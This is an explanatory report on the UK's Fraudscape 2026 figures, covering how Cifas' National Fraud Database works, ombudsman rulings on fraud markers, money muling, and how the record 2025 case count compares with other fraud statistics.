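# The Fraudscape 2026 report: the UK's record 444,000 fraud cases and the part played by AI

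## What is the National Fraud Database, and what counts as a case?

Fraudscape is the annual report of Cifas, a British not-for-profit body through which banks, telecoms firms, retailers, insurers and others share records of fraud. *Fraudscape 2026*, published on 12 March 2026, reports that members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record and 6% more than the year before. Each case is an entry that a member made in a shared register, the National Fraud Database (NFD), after concluding that someone had committed or attempted fraud. Cifas' chief executive, Mike Haley, said that artificial intelligence was accelerating fraud.

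A trade association of consumer lenders set up Cifas in 1988 as the Credit Industry Fraud Avoidance System. Its membership has since spread well beyond credit and now numbers nearly 800. The Independent (2025) lists building societies, car firms, gambling companies and public bodies among the members.

Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, an organisation may search other members' cases only if it files its own. Cifas justifies this sharing on the grounds that fraudsters operate at volume and across sectors, looking for organisations with weaknesses, so what a bank discovers may help a phone company. Filing is compulsory because a firm that only searched would benefit from other members' investigations without contributing. Members must file everyone involved for whom the evidence meets the standard of proof. They must also have told people beforehand, in a data-protection notice,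 that they may search for and file information about them.

### From suspicion to search

In an invented example, a man buys the personal details of a real woman, Helen Marsh, and uses them to apply for a credit card at a bank that is a member of Cifas. The bank searches the NFD and finds nothing. But its own checks show that the photograph on the driving licence he uploaded looks edited and that the mobile number on the form has no link to Ms Marsh. The bank traces the real Ms Marsh, and when she says she has not applied for anything, it refuses the card.

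The bank must now file a case of identity fraud with the details from the application. According to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*, a leaflet about the database, these can include name, address, date of birth, contact and employment details, document details, and device identifiers such as an IP address. The bank also lists Ms Marsh in the case, as a victim of impersonation. Other members can see the entry straight away because, according to Cifas' website, the database updates in real time.

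Ten days later the man applies for a phone contract, again as Helen Marsh and with the same mobile number. The phone company's search finds the bank's case. Cifas tells consumers in the leaflet that a member must not reject an application just because of a match, and has to investigate further. So the phone company makes its own enquiries, reaches Ms Marsh, refuses the contract and files a second case. He might have been detected even under a new name. Cifas' *National Fraud Database features* describes a facial-matching tool, which lets a member upload an image as part of a search, and CaseLink, which shows the connections between cases as a diagram.

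When the real Ms Marsh applies for a car loan a few months later, the lender sees that she is at risk of impersonation. Her application takes a little longer because the lender first checks that it came from her.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much investigation follows a match in practice. In the notice that members give to applicants, Cifas warns that a member may automatically decide that someone poses a fraud risk, and may then refuse them a service. The notice covers all of a member's fraud checks, not just the NFD search, so it does not flatly contradict the leaflet. But the two documents give applicants rather different impressions of how much human attention a match will get.

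### The standard of proof

A member's hunch is not enough for a case. The principles set a standard with four parts, all of which the member must satisfy:

1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or other financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of the database's case types.
4. The member has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud. This part falls away if the member has an obligation to provide the product, or if the person has already had the full benefit of it. A borrower who has drawn and spent an entire loan, for instance, leaves the lender nothing to refuse.

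The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, has had to interpret the first two parts. In *DRN-6276164*, a 2026 decision about TSB, the ombudsman quoted a fuller version of the evidence rule, under which the member must be able to report the person's conduct to the police with confidence. This sets a standard of evidence and does not oblige the bank to call the police. The ombudsman added that a bank should not file a case against a customer who acted unwittingly.

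Filings most easily go wrong on intent, because people can give false information through inattention as well as by lying. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-2475076*, from early 2021, concerned a man who applied for a Halifax mortgage through a broker in 2015. The electronic form recorded that he had no court judgments against him, but he had one from some years earlier, which he said he had paid off and thought irrelevant. Halifax declined the mortgage and recorded him on the National Fraud Database, apparently without asking him or the broker anything. The ombudsman accepted that the man might have meant to deceive the lender. But the form followed a template, so nobody could say how the broker had put the question or what the man had answered, and he might have dealt with it in a couple of seconds in the middle of a long list. Because Halifax had made no real enquiries, it could not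 show fraud rather than a mistake, and it had to remove the entry.

### The case types

The third part of the standard links every case to a type. The first four definitions below follow Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), which announced its half-year figures, except that identity fraud here also includes invented identities. The examples are hypothetical.

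| Case type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | Using a stolen or invented identity to obtain a product or account | A man takes out a credit card in a stranger's name |
| Account takeover ("facility takeover" in Cifas's terms) | Seizing control of someone's existing account | A criminal logs in to a shopper's account with her stolen password, changes the delivery address and orders a phone |
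| Misuse of facility | Fraudulent use of an account by its genuine holder | A student lets a stranger pass stolen money through his current account |
| False application | An application by a genuine person that contains false information or leaves out key facts | A would-be borrower edits a bank statement to show a higher salary |
| Asset conversion | Selling goods that the customer does not own, usually a vehicle | A driver sells a car that still belongs to the finance company |
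| False insurance claim | Claiming on a policy for something untrue | A policyholder reports the theft of a watch that never existed |

The last two types are rare. Each accounted for a little over 300 of the nearly 277,000 cases in the edition of Cifas' *Fraudscape* that covers 2014. The student in the third row is a money mule, someone who lets criminal money pass through their account. Cifas counts muling within misuse of facility, and its members got a separate category for filing it in time for the 2025 figures. Misuse of facility also covers less serious conduct, such as paying in an altered cheque or knowingly making a payment that will bounce. Fraud by a member's own staff goes into a different register, the Insider Threat Database. *Fraudscape* draws on that register too, but the 444,000 cases all come from the NFD.

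These types sort cases by what the person did, not by the tools used. A bank statement counts as a false application whether the borrower altered it with ordinary editing software or produced it with AI. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to pass as a real person; a criminal might hold one up to a bank's camera during an identity check. A synthetic identity belongs to no real person. TransUnion's *Fraud Terms Explained in Plain English* describes it as a blend of real and false information, though a criminal can also invent every detail, with or without AI. Opening an account with a synthetic identity is identity fraud, even though the criminal isn't impersonating a real person.

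### What the number leaves out

Cifas members decide for themselves whether to file a case. No court hears the evidence, so a case is not a conviction, and the person named may not know about it until much later. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-6276539*, a man denied making the mortgage application that led Barclays to file a case against him. The bank held a copy of his driving licence, a selfie taken when the application was made and a bank statement that its checks had shown to be false. The ombudsman left the entry in place and noted that a filing does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Cifas now uses the phrase "fraud-risk cases", which is a fair description because the entries are warnings to other members, backed by evidence.

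An attempted fraud counts as a case even if nobody loses money. Because of the fourth part of the standard, the member has usually turned the applicant away or closed the account. Barclays never lent the man anything, and the imaginary fraudster who posed as Helen Marsh got neither a credit card nor a phone, but his attempts still led to two cases. Filings can rise because there is more fraud, because members detect a larger share of it, or because they file more of what they detect.

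The number of victims also differs from the number of cases. Ms Marsh is one victim in two cases. When a fraudster uses a wholly invented identity, there is a case but nobody has been impersonated, while a single mule's account may have taken in money from a dozen people. No case type covers people tricked into sending a payment to a criminal, which banks call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Cifas runs a separate service for those victims, APP Victim Check. Their losses appear in the NFD only if a member files a case against somebody else, such as the holder of the account that received the money.

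The NFD deliberately includes innocent people. Under the principles, members are to file them for their own protection and distinguish them clearly from anyone else in the case. Cifas labels them "Victim of Impersonation" or "Victim of Takeover" and keeps each label for 13 months. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4003502*, a man complained that Halifax had first told him it had added nothing to the database and then refused to remove his entry, which he believed was harming his applications elsewhere. Halifax replied that it had recorded him as a victim of impersonation and that the entry gave him extra protection.

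### What an entry does to the person named

The consequences are heavier for someone on file as a suspected fraudster. Banks and their customers usually call such an entry a marker. It can stay for up to six years, and Cifas warns applicants that other organisations may refuse them services, credit or a job because of it. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's consumer guide *Fraud markers*, the usual results of a mistaken entry are that a bank closes the person's account, other banks decline to open one, and a lender rejects their mortgage application. Markers on people under 18 can be shorter. In two decisions about teenagers, the ombudsman put the term at two years.

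Many people discover by accident that they have a fraud marker. A credit report shows only the markers that protect victims, so a person with another kind can have a clean report and still be refused repeatedly. The man in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4993723* learned in February 2024, after a bank turned him down, that Startline Motor Finance had recorded a marker against him over an application made a year earlier. Startline at first stood by the marker, but when the ombudsman service asked for its evidence, it accepted that his documents were not false and removed the entry. He said the marker had also raised his insurance premiums and made him fail vetting with his employer, putting his job at risk. The ombudsman found no proof that it had caused the failed vetting or the higher premiums, but accepted that some lenders had probably rejected him because of it, and awarded him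 £300.

People can check for a marker by asking Cifas for a free copy of their data. Cifas has one calendar month to reply. The reply names the organisation that filed the case, gives the date, case type and reasons, and may list the organisations that have searched for the person. Anyone who disputes a marker must first contact the member that filed it, which can amend or delete the entry. Cifas reports that most disputes end at this stage. If the member upholds the entry, the person can ask Cifas for an independent review. Cifas says a marker is very rarely removed if the review finds the evidence sound. It also advises people to avoid companies that charge a fee and guarantee removal.

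Customers of financial firms can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the firm rejects their complaint or sends no final answer within eight weeks. The service can hear complaints only against the firm that filed the entry, not against Cifas, and the firm must justify the entry. In its *Fraud markers* guidance for businesses, the service asks for fraud reports from other banks, recordings of calls in which the bank questioned the customer, account statements from the six months before the disputed payments, and electronic records of how those payments were authorised. Anyone can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

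### Two teenagers and their Monzo accounts

Two decisions from 2025, both written by ombudsman Sandra Quinn, show how much the outcome depends on that evidence. In each case, Monzo had recorded a teenager on the database after a buyer paid for goods that never arrived.

Quinn let the marker stand in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5564238*. In July 2024 another bank told Monzo that a customer had sent £55 to a 16-year-old girl's account for a pair of trainers and received nothing. Monzo found a series of incoming payments to the account, each matched by spending in shops on the girl's debit card. Five mobile phones were linked to the account, and some were also linked to other frauds. The girl said that she had lost her card and suggested that somebody had taken over the account. But her own phone had been in use at the time of the disputed payment, and some of the money had gone on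 to a person she knew, which a stranger was unlikely to have arranged. Quinn was certain that the girl was not telling the truth, but said that the marker was justified by how the account had been used and that the lie alone would not have been enough.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5890520*, the ombudsman, Quinn, ordered Monzo to remove a boy's entry from the National Fraud Database. The boy had opened his account in January 2024, shortly before he turned 17, and by March Monzo had received four fraud reports about payments into it, mostly for football tickets that did not exist. He told Monzo that someone who wanted to invest in cryptocurrency had needed an account and had promised him a share of the profit. He gave the ombudsman service, where his mother represented him, a different story about a friend who resold things. Quinn concluded that he had told Monzo the truth and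 lied to the service, probably because he feared his mother's disapproval.

Monzo argued that the boy had sold his account. Quinn saw no evidence that he had received any money, and accepted that the third party had used the boy's card to withdraw the cash before the boy knew about it. The boy had broken the terms of his account by lending it out. But it was impossible to establish whether he had known that it might be used for fraud, and suspecting that he had known did not meet Cifas's standard. By then the marker had only about three months left.

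Other ombudsmen have decided against the customer when faced with the same kind of doubt. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6262790*, from 2026, concerned a woman whose mortgage application to Barclays included a bank statement with a second salary that her real statement did not show. She blamed a middleman she had dealt with over WhatsApp. The ombudsman, Simon Pugh, thought it likely that she had sent the man her genuine statements, and he did not rule out that she had been deceived. But he kept the marker because he also could not rule out that she knew about the alteration. He asked first whether the bank met the standard when it filed the marker, and then whether later evidence had removed the grounds for suspicion. He set out the same method in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6166928*, about HSBC. Under this method, once the bank has met the standard, any remaining doubt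 counts against the customer. Quinn, by contrast, found that the doubt about what the boy knew meant Monzo had not met the standard when it filed.

Published decisions can't be used to estimate the database's error rate, because they cover only people who discovered a marker and pursued the complaint to the end. They do show two kinds of error. Monzo's filing concerned a real fraud, since someone did cheat the buyers of those football tickets, but the evidence against the boy was not strong enough. Startline filed a marker against a man over documents it later accepted were not false, so there was no fraud to count.

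## What did the 2025 figures show, and what drove the rise?

Cifas members filed 444,993 cases in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Fraud Cases Surge to All-Time High* (2026), which gives exact counts where Cifas rounds. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2025* (2025) gives a total of 421,000 for 2024. The table compares the two years to the nearest thousand. Its fourth row is each year's total minus the three large types.

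| Case type | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | almost 250,000 | 242,000 | −8,000 | 54% |
| Misuse of facility | 74,000 | 106,000 | +32,000 | 24% |
| Account takeover | 74,000 | 78,000 | +4,000 | 18% |
| All other types | 23,000 | 19,000 | −4,000 | 4% |
| Total | 421,000 | 445,000 | +24,000 | 100% |

False applications make up most of the fourth row. Members filed more than 21,000 of them in 2024, and the most common reason, in 30% of cases, was a false document. The whole row had fewer than 19,000 cases in 2025, so false applications must have fallen by at least a tenth. Cifas' March 2026 press release does not mention this fall.

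Identity fraud was the most common type by a wide margin, and account takeover came third. Takeovers rose 6% and identity fraud fell 3%, though some press coverage suggested otherwise. Invezz's *AI-driven fraud surge puts UK mobile banking and online accounts at risk* (2026) opened with criminals using AI to take over personal accounts, and its summary said takeover and identity fraud were both surging. The press release may have encouraged this reading. In it, Cifas combines the two as 72% of all cases, discusses takeover first, and covers misuse of facility, which grew far more than either, only after both. Cifas also says the two cause most of the harm, but a count of cases can't establish that, because a blocked credit card application and an emptied account each count as one.

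### Products and victims

Plastic cards were the most common target of identity fraud in 2025, with about 87,000 cases, or 36% of the total. Bank accounts followed with more than 63,000 cases, up 10%, and insurance had more than 16,000, up 26%. These figures come from the full edition of *Fraudscape 2026*, as reported in Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. The article also reports a 455% rise for personal instant-access and easy-access accounts but gives no count, so the rise could be a few hundred cases or many thousands.

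Takeovers were more concentrated, with mobile phone products, online retail accounts and personal credit cards accounting for about 90% of them. Phones were well ahead of the other two. Bank accounts made up 73% of misuse of facility in the first half of 2025, according to Cifas' *AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information* (2025).

People aged 61 and over are the most frequent victims, making up 25% of identity fraud victims and 29% of takeover victims in 2024. Their share of takeovers reached 32% in the first half of 2025, according to Archer (2025) in *Expert reflections*, a fraud consultant's commentary on that year's half-year update. In the first half of 2026, identity fraud rose most among people aged 21 to 30, by 32%. Cifas wrote then that "most" identity fraud victims were 61 or over, which probably means they were the largest group, since they made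 up only a quarter of victims in 2024.

### Where the extra cases came from

Misuse of facility rose by about 32,000 cases in 2025, more than the net increase of 24,000 across all fraud types. Takeovers rose by about 4,000, but identity fraud fell by about twice as much, so the two together went from about 324,000 cases to 320,000. Without the rise in misuse, the database would have received about 2% fewer cases than in 2024, and the 2025 total would not have been a record.

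The pattern was quite different in 2024, when filings grew by about 48,000. A 76% jump in takeovers accounted for roughly two-thirds of that increase, while misuse rose by only 1%.

The growth in 2025 also came mostly in the second half of the year. According to Archer, filings in the first half were only 1% higher than a year earlier. Subtracting the half-year figures from the annual totals gives about 228,000 cases for the second half of 2025, up from about 206,000 for the second half of 2024. Misuse cases rose from roughly 36,000 to 55,000 between the same two periods.

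Cifas attributes the fall in identity fraud to criminals moving from applying for products in other people's names to taking over existing accounts, particularly for mobile phones. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first half of 2025, identity fraud was 7% lower than a year earlier, a drop of about 9,000 cases. Over the same period, by Archer's figures, takeovers of telecoms accounts rose 73% to 26,166, an increase of about 11,000. Those figures are consistent with a switch, but takeovers as a whole rose by only 1%, because those of online retail accounts fell by 62%. Biometric Update also lists communications among five sectors where identity fraud increased in 2025. If that is right, both kinds of fraud increased in the sector where criminals had supposedly switched from one to the other.

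Identity fraud fell by about 8,000 cases overall, even though bank accounts and insurance alone added about 9,000. If cases also rose in the other three listed sectors, the sectors outside the list must have lost at least 17,000 between them. Cifas does not name those sectors in its press release, so it is hard to tell whether criminals changed their methods, found those sectors better defended, or went on as before while a few Cifas members reported fewer cases.

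The type of fraud behind the 2025 record is committed by genuine customers using their own accounts, which they can open without a deepfake or a synthetic identity. AI could still help at an earlier stage. In August 2025, Archer forecast that criminals would use AI-driven chatbots to recruit money mules in large numbers, but Archer gives no count of mules recruited this way.

### Money mules

Money muling is the most organised form of misuse of facility. A fraudster who tricks a pensioner into sending £3,000 can't safely receive the money in his own name, because the pensioner's bank would see where it went. He needs the account of someone else, a mule, to receive it, and ideally several more accounts to move it through, so that it is hard to trace by the time the pensioner complains.

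Cifas lists fake jobs, "business opportunities" and overpayment in online sales among the ways criminals recruit people to move stolen money. In a typical fake job, the recruit believes she is processing payments for a company. She receives money in her account, keeps a commission and forwards the rest. Overpayment can catch people who were not looking for work. Suppose a student sells a bicycle online for £200 and the buyer sends £900. He apologises and asks her to send the extra £700 to his cousin. The £900 came from the victim of another fraud, so the student has passed on most of the stolen money, and her name is on the account that received it.

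Other recruits better understand what they are doing. According to Archer, recruiters approach young people on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and encrypted messaging apps, and present muling as a risk-free side hustle. People under 30 accounted for 61% of suspected mule cases in 2024 and 57% of mule cases in the first half of 2026, when people under 21 accounted for 17%.

Direct evidence from money mules is scarce. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the first British studies to include mules' own accounts, *Lived experiences of money muling*, for the Home Office. They put hypothetical offers to members of the public and surveyed 208 people who showed some willingness to accept, 99 of whom had already moved money for someone. They also interviewed nine former mules and eleven professionals who work with mules.

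In the survey, 80% of the muling began with a request from someone the person knew, either online or offline. Trust in that person mattered more than the money, and many people thought they were doing a favour. About half of the respondents had never heard the term "money muling" or did not know what it meant. Muling usually lasted less than a month, and 36% of the reported instances happened only once. When a recruit hesitated, recruiters could move from persuasion to threats. Mules who were in an abusive relationship with their recruiter found it almost impossible to stop without leaving the relationship.

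These percentages may not hold for mules in general. The researchers surveyed only people who were open to such offers, and excluded anyone under 18 from the interviews. The nine interviewees were aged 24 to 40, seven were women, and none had known they were moving criminal money. The interviews therefore offer little evidence about teenagers who sell access to their accounts knowing roughly what it is for. The researchers had difficulty finding even nine people to interview, although they started with 159 contacts.

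Jeffreson and colleagues distinguish complicit mules, who knowingly take part, from witting ones, who ignore obvious warning signs, and unwitting ones, who don't know they are doing anything illegal. The distinction matters for the National Fraud Database because Cifas' guidance requires members to speak to customers and establish whether they acted wittingly, as the ombudsman explains in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6130608*, a decision about Revolut. An unwitting mule should therefore not have a fraud marker. Yet former mules in the Home Office study told the interviewers about closed accounts and fraud markers. Their banks may have misjudged them, or some may have known more than they later admitted. The Monzo decisions show how hard it can be to tell whether a customer acted wittingly.

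### How the money moves

*Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on what happens to the money after it reaches a mule account. It is a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. Lloyds Banking Group funded the research and supplied records of £7.2 million that left known mule accounts during eight weeks in the summer of 2024.

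Nearly 28% of the money that mules received left their accounts within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% was still there a day later. Most of the money, 57%, went out through Faster Payments, the system that moves money between British bank accounts almost instantly, and the average transfer was £532. One digital firm received a fifth of these transfers by value.

Debit card payments made up nearly another fifth of the money, with more than 12,000 purchases averaging £107. Many were for food, drink and taxis, so some of the proceeds apparently paid for living expenses. But large sums also went to businesses that could move the money on. Of the card payments, a company that sends money abroad received the largest total, and a cryptocurrency exchange received the third largest. A further 10% of the money was withdrawn as cash.

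About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks, because a modest payment into an account with years of ordinary activity attracts little notice. The age of the accounts also means that a bank can't catch most of these mules when they open their accounts. The data come from a single bank, and the results may differ at digital banks, whose customers tend to be newer.

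Criminals also launder money through accounts they opened in strangers' names or took over. Banks file those cases as identity fraud or account takeover, so the misuse figures do not include every account that receives stolen money.

### How much of the rise is better recording?

Stephen Dalton, Cifas' director of intelligence, said in the press release that rising cases reflected both the scale of offending and improved reporting by organisations. He did not say how much each contributed. The published figures allow a rough test of several explanations.

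The most concrete change is a new filing reason, which is a label within a case type that records what the member found. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that members gained one called "funds received – money muling" in 2025, and the press release says that more than 22,000 cases followed. Most or all of these must be part of the 106,000 cases of misuse, because subtracting identity fraud, takeover and misuse from the total leaves fewer than 19,000 cases. Cifas introduces the 22,000 as "in addition" to the misuse cases, which makes them sound like a separate group.

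If members would have filed none of those 22,000 cases without the new reason, misuse would still have reached about 84,000, which is 10,000 more than in 2024. The new reason can therefore explain at most about 70% of the growth in misuse. The true proportion must be lower, because members were filing cases against mules long before 2025. Archer mentions an older reason that they still use, "funds received, conduct unexplained". If a bank in 2025 used the new reason for a case it would previously have filed under the old one, the total did not change.

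The new label also makes it difficult to compare mule figures across years. Cifas's 2024 figure of 34,476 counted cases with evidence of behaviour "indicative of money muling", according to Rowe in *Fraud climbs*. A case could presumably qualify whatever reason the member had chosen. The 2025 figure of 22,000 counts cases filed under the new category, so the drop of about a third doesn't show that muling fell in a year when misuse rose by 43%.

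Two counts of mule activity for the first half of 2025 differ by a factor of about two. In August 2025, Archer reported more than 16,000 cases for the period, down 17% on the year before. A year later, Cifas announced more than 13,000 mule cases for the first half of 2026 and called this a 69% increase. That implies only about 7,700 cases for the first half of 2025 (13,000 divided by 1.69), about half of what Archer reported. The 69% increase must therefore be based on a narrower count, most likely of cases filed under the new filing reason.

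If about 7,700 of the 22,000 cases in 2025 came in the first half, about 14,000 came in the second. The 13,000 in the first half of 2026 is no higher. One would expect a count to nearly double within a year and then level off as members get used to a new label. A real wave of muling in late 2025 could produce the same pattern, but Infosecurity Magazine also attributes some of the 69% increase to the new reason and to better detection.

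The older, broader count suggests that muling did not drive the rise, at least in the first half of 2025. Mule cases fell by 17% on that count, while misuse of facility as a whole rose by 35%. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* attributes the fall largely to fewer cases among people under 30. If all of these mule cases belong to misuse of facility, the rest of the category nearly doubled, from about 18,500 cases to 35,000.

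Some of that growth took place outside banking. Cifas reported that misuse of bank accounts rose by 20% in the first half of 2025, compared with 35% for the whole category. Misuse of other products must therefore have roughly doubled, and it accounted for slightly more than half of the additional cases. Cifas's announcement doesn't break down these other products, but it lists economic pressure and "normalised first-party fraud" among the causes of fraud in general. People commit first-party fraud in their own names, for instance by falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. In a survey that Cifas published in May 2026, half of UK adults called such fraud reasonable. It is plausible, then, that ordinary customers contributed to the rise, though an opinion poll can't show that more of them cheated in 2025 than in 2024.

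Better detection is also a plausible cause, particularly at banks. In 2024 the UK introduced rules requiring payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Westmore and Owen expected the rules to make firms tighten their controls over transfers. In Payment Expert's *UK identity fraud rises as criminals target payment products* (2026), Renuka Rawlins of the Payments Association, an industry body, said that they had done so. A bank that has to bear part of the loss has more reason to look for the mule who received the money. The timing fits the rise in misuse, but the connection is an inference, and the rules would explain little of the growth in misuse of products other than bank accounts.

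Growth in Cifas' membership probably explains less. Cifas had over 775 members when it published the 2024 figures and nearly 800 when it published the 2025 figures, an increase of about 3% at most. Its home page still listed "over 775" in November 2026. If new members filed as many cases as existing ones, they might account for up to half of the 6% rise in the total, but only a small part of the 43% rise in misuse. This estimate could be wrong, because one large bank could file more cases than dozens of small lenders, and the membership count does not show who joined.

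Archer sees evidence that telecoms firms file too few of the fraud cases they know about. If they file more, the database will show more account takeovers, even if criminals take over no more phone accounts than before.

### The first half of 2026

Members filed more than 220,000 cases between January and June 2026, compared with 217,000 in the same months of 2025. Cifas called this the highest total for any first half, but it was lower than the roughly 228,000 cases filed in the preceding six months.

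Identity fraud was growing again, up 9% to 129,490 cases by Payment Expert's count, and made up 59% of the total. That was slightly more than the roughly 127,000 cases in the first half of 2024, so the 2025 decline had been reversed within a year. Plastic cards drove the rise. Identity fraud involving them grew by a third, or nearly 15,000 cases, to 59,747, while identity fraud as a whole grew by only about 11,000. Cases involving loans also rose, by 49% to 10,604, while those involving bank accounts fell by 7%. Filings for impersonating people at their real addresses rose 12%, while filings for a "false identity" fell.

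Takeovers rose along with identity fraud, by 5% to 39,878, which one would not expect if criminals had been giving up identity fraud in favour of takeovers. Takeovers of online retail accounts increased by 84% to 9,526, but they had fallen by 62% the year before and were still about 30% below their level in the first half of 2024. Unauthorised SIM swaps, in which a criminal moves a victim's phone number to his own SIM card, rose much faster than takeovers as a whole.

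Cifas' announcement gave no total for misuse of facility, but the mule figures allow an estimate. Members filed just over 13,000 mule cases, and these made up 30% of all misuse:

13,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 43,000

Subtracting identity fraud and takeovers from the 220,000 cases gives a similar estimate. That leaves about 50,600 cases for misuse and all the smaller types. The smaller types came to about 10,000 in the first half of 2025, and if they stayed at that level, misuse was around 41,000. Both estimates are well below the 51,000 cases of a year earlier, so misuse of facility, which drove the 2025 record, had apparently fallen by 15% to 20%.

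That fall is some evidence against the view that better recording explains most of the 2025 increase. Members were still using the new filing reason, and Cifas' chief executive, Mike Haley, was still citing greater reporting and stronger detection. If these improvements were lasting, they should have kept recorded misuse near its new level. Some of the 2025 increase therefore seems to have been temporary. It may have been a real surge in fraud that then subsided, or a burst of filing by a few members, for instance as they cleared a backlog.

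## How does the total compare with other measures of UK fraud?

The NFD alone can't show whether its record total reflects more fraud or fuller recording, but three other sources offer a check. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates fraud from the Crime Survey for England and Wales and published its latest results on 22 October 2026. Banks and card issuers report their customers' losses to the trade body UK Finance, which adds them up in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Victims can report fraud to the police through Report Fraud, the City of London Police service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025.

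### Who counts what

| Source | Who supplies the information | Area | Unit | Latest total | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Cifas members | UK | Cases of fraud or attempted fraud | 445,000 (2025) | +6% |
| Crime Survey | A sample of people aged 16 and over | England and Wales | Incidents, reported or not | 4.5 million (year to June 2026) | +11% |
| UK Finance | 35 banks, card issuers and payment firms | UK | Cards or accounts that lost money | 4.06 million (2025) | +11% |
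| Report Fraud | Victims who come forward | England and Wales | Offences reported | 348,944 (year to June 2026) | +15% |

Crime Survey interviewers question about 31,000 people a year, face to face, about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months. ONS then scales up the answers to everyone living in a household. The estimate includes fraud that nobody reported, and changes in how banks or the police record fraud don't affect it. It leaves out tourists, businesses, and people in care homes, prisons and student halls of residence. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a guide to the quality of the figures, the response rate was 48% in the year to March 2026, down from 70% before the pandemic. ONS's review concluded that the fall had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

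The rise in fraud from 4.1 million incidents to 4.5 million is statistically significant, which means that chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain it. ONS says when a change is not significant, as it did for the rise in headline crime, the survey's main total, from 9.3 million incidents to 9.7 million.

UK Finance counts a fraud only if money was lost. It counts cards and accounts instead of people, so a thief who uses two of one person's cards creates two cases. It records the full loss even if the bank later recovers the money. The figures cover only the firms that contribute, and Revolut, for example, is not listed as a contributor.

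Only one in eight frauds is reported to the police or Action Fraud, according to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a news summary of ONS's results for the year to March 2025. Public reports are fewer still, at about one for every thirteen incidents in the latest survey. Report Fraud takes reports from the whole UK, but the published totals cover only victims with a postcode in England or Wales. ONS attributes some of the 15% increase to improvements in the reporting system.

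### Three frauds and where they would appear

The table shows where three hypothetical frauds, all in Leeds in the same week, would count. In the first, a thief uses a woman's card details to buy headphones for £130, and her bank refunds her. In the second, someone applies for a £5,000 loan in a man's name, and the lender, a Cifas member, detects the impersonation and refuses. In the third, a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a pensioner to transfer £8,000 of savings to a "safe account". This assumes that the victims' banks contribute to UK Finance's figures and that all three victims are in the survey sample.

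| Incident | NFD | Crime Survey | UK Finance | Report Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment, refunded | Normally no | Yes, if she mentions it | Yes | Only if she reports it |
| Loan refused because the identity was stolen | Yes, as identity fraud | Possibly, if he knows about it | No, because no money was lost | Yes, through Cifas, if it meets the police counting rules |
| Savings transferred | Not for the victim, but the receiving account may lead to a case | Yes, if she mentions it | Yes | Only if she reports it |

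Buying things with stolen card details is by far the most common kind of fraud, and it accounts for most of the gap between the survey's 4.5 million incidents and the NFD's 445,000 cases. UK Finance counted 3.2 million such purchases online, by phone or by post in 2025, 79% of its total. The thief has neither applied for a product nor taken control of an account, so the purchase doesn't fit any of the NFD's case types. In the survey, 2.8 million incidents were bank and credit account fraud, the category that includes misuse of card details. The rest included goods that never arrived and fees paid for prizes that did not exist.

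The survey excludes fraud against organisations, but the NFD includes it. In about 125,000 of the NFD's 2025 cases, mostly misuse of facility and false applications, the target was usually the member organisation itself. The other 320,000 were identity fraud or account takeover. Even if each of those had a victim in England or Wales who knew about it and would have told an interviewer, they would make up only about 7% of the survey's 4.5 million.

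### Cifas cases in the police figures

Recorded fraud depends partly on the NFD, because Cifas passes cases to Report Fraud. ONS counted 405,990 of these referrals in the year to June 2026, 8% more than the year before. Members filed roughly 448,000 cases with the NFD over the same 12 months, up about 6%. The growth in referrals therefore largely reflects the growth in NFD cases and isn't independent evidence for Cifas' figures.

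The rules for recording fraud reports as crimes also changed during that year. Until 4 December 2025, according to ONS, only reports that the public made directly to Action Fraud were recorded as crimes. Cifas and UK Finance shared selected reports, which the police kept as intelligence. Cifas now shares every report that could amount to a crime, and those that meet the Home Office's counting rules are recorded as crimes. The police still keep UK Finance's reports only as intelligence.

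Reports from UK Finance rose by 79% to about 1 million, which the ONS attributes mainly to closer engagement with the trade body's members. Adding the reports from the public, Cifas and UK Finance gives about 1.75 million, roughly 40% more than a year earlier. Most of that apparent increase comes from banks passing on more of what they already knew. The 348,944 direct reports from the public are a better guide to the trend in what victims experience, though the new reporting system affects them too.

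### Is fraud really 45% of crime?

In Cifas' press release for *Fraudscape 2026*, Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency said that fraud made up 45% of all crime in England and Wales. The percentage does not come from the NFD. The UK Government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* bases it on the Crime Survey for the year to September 2025. Professional Security Magazine gives that survey's estimate as 4,153,000 frauds, and ONS put headline crime at around 9.3 million incidents:

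4,153,000 ÷ 9,300,000 ≈ 45%

On the figures for the year to June 2026, the share is about 46%.

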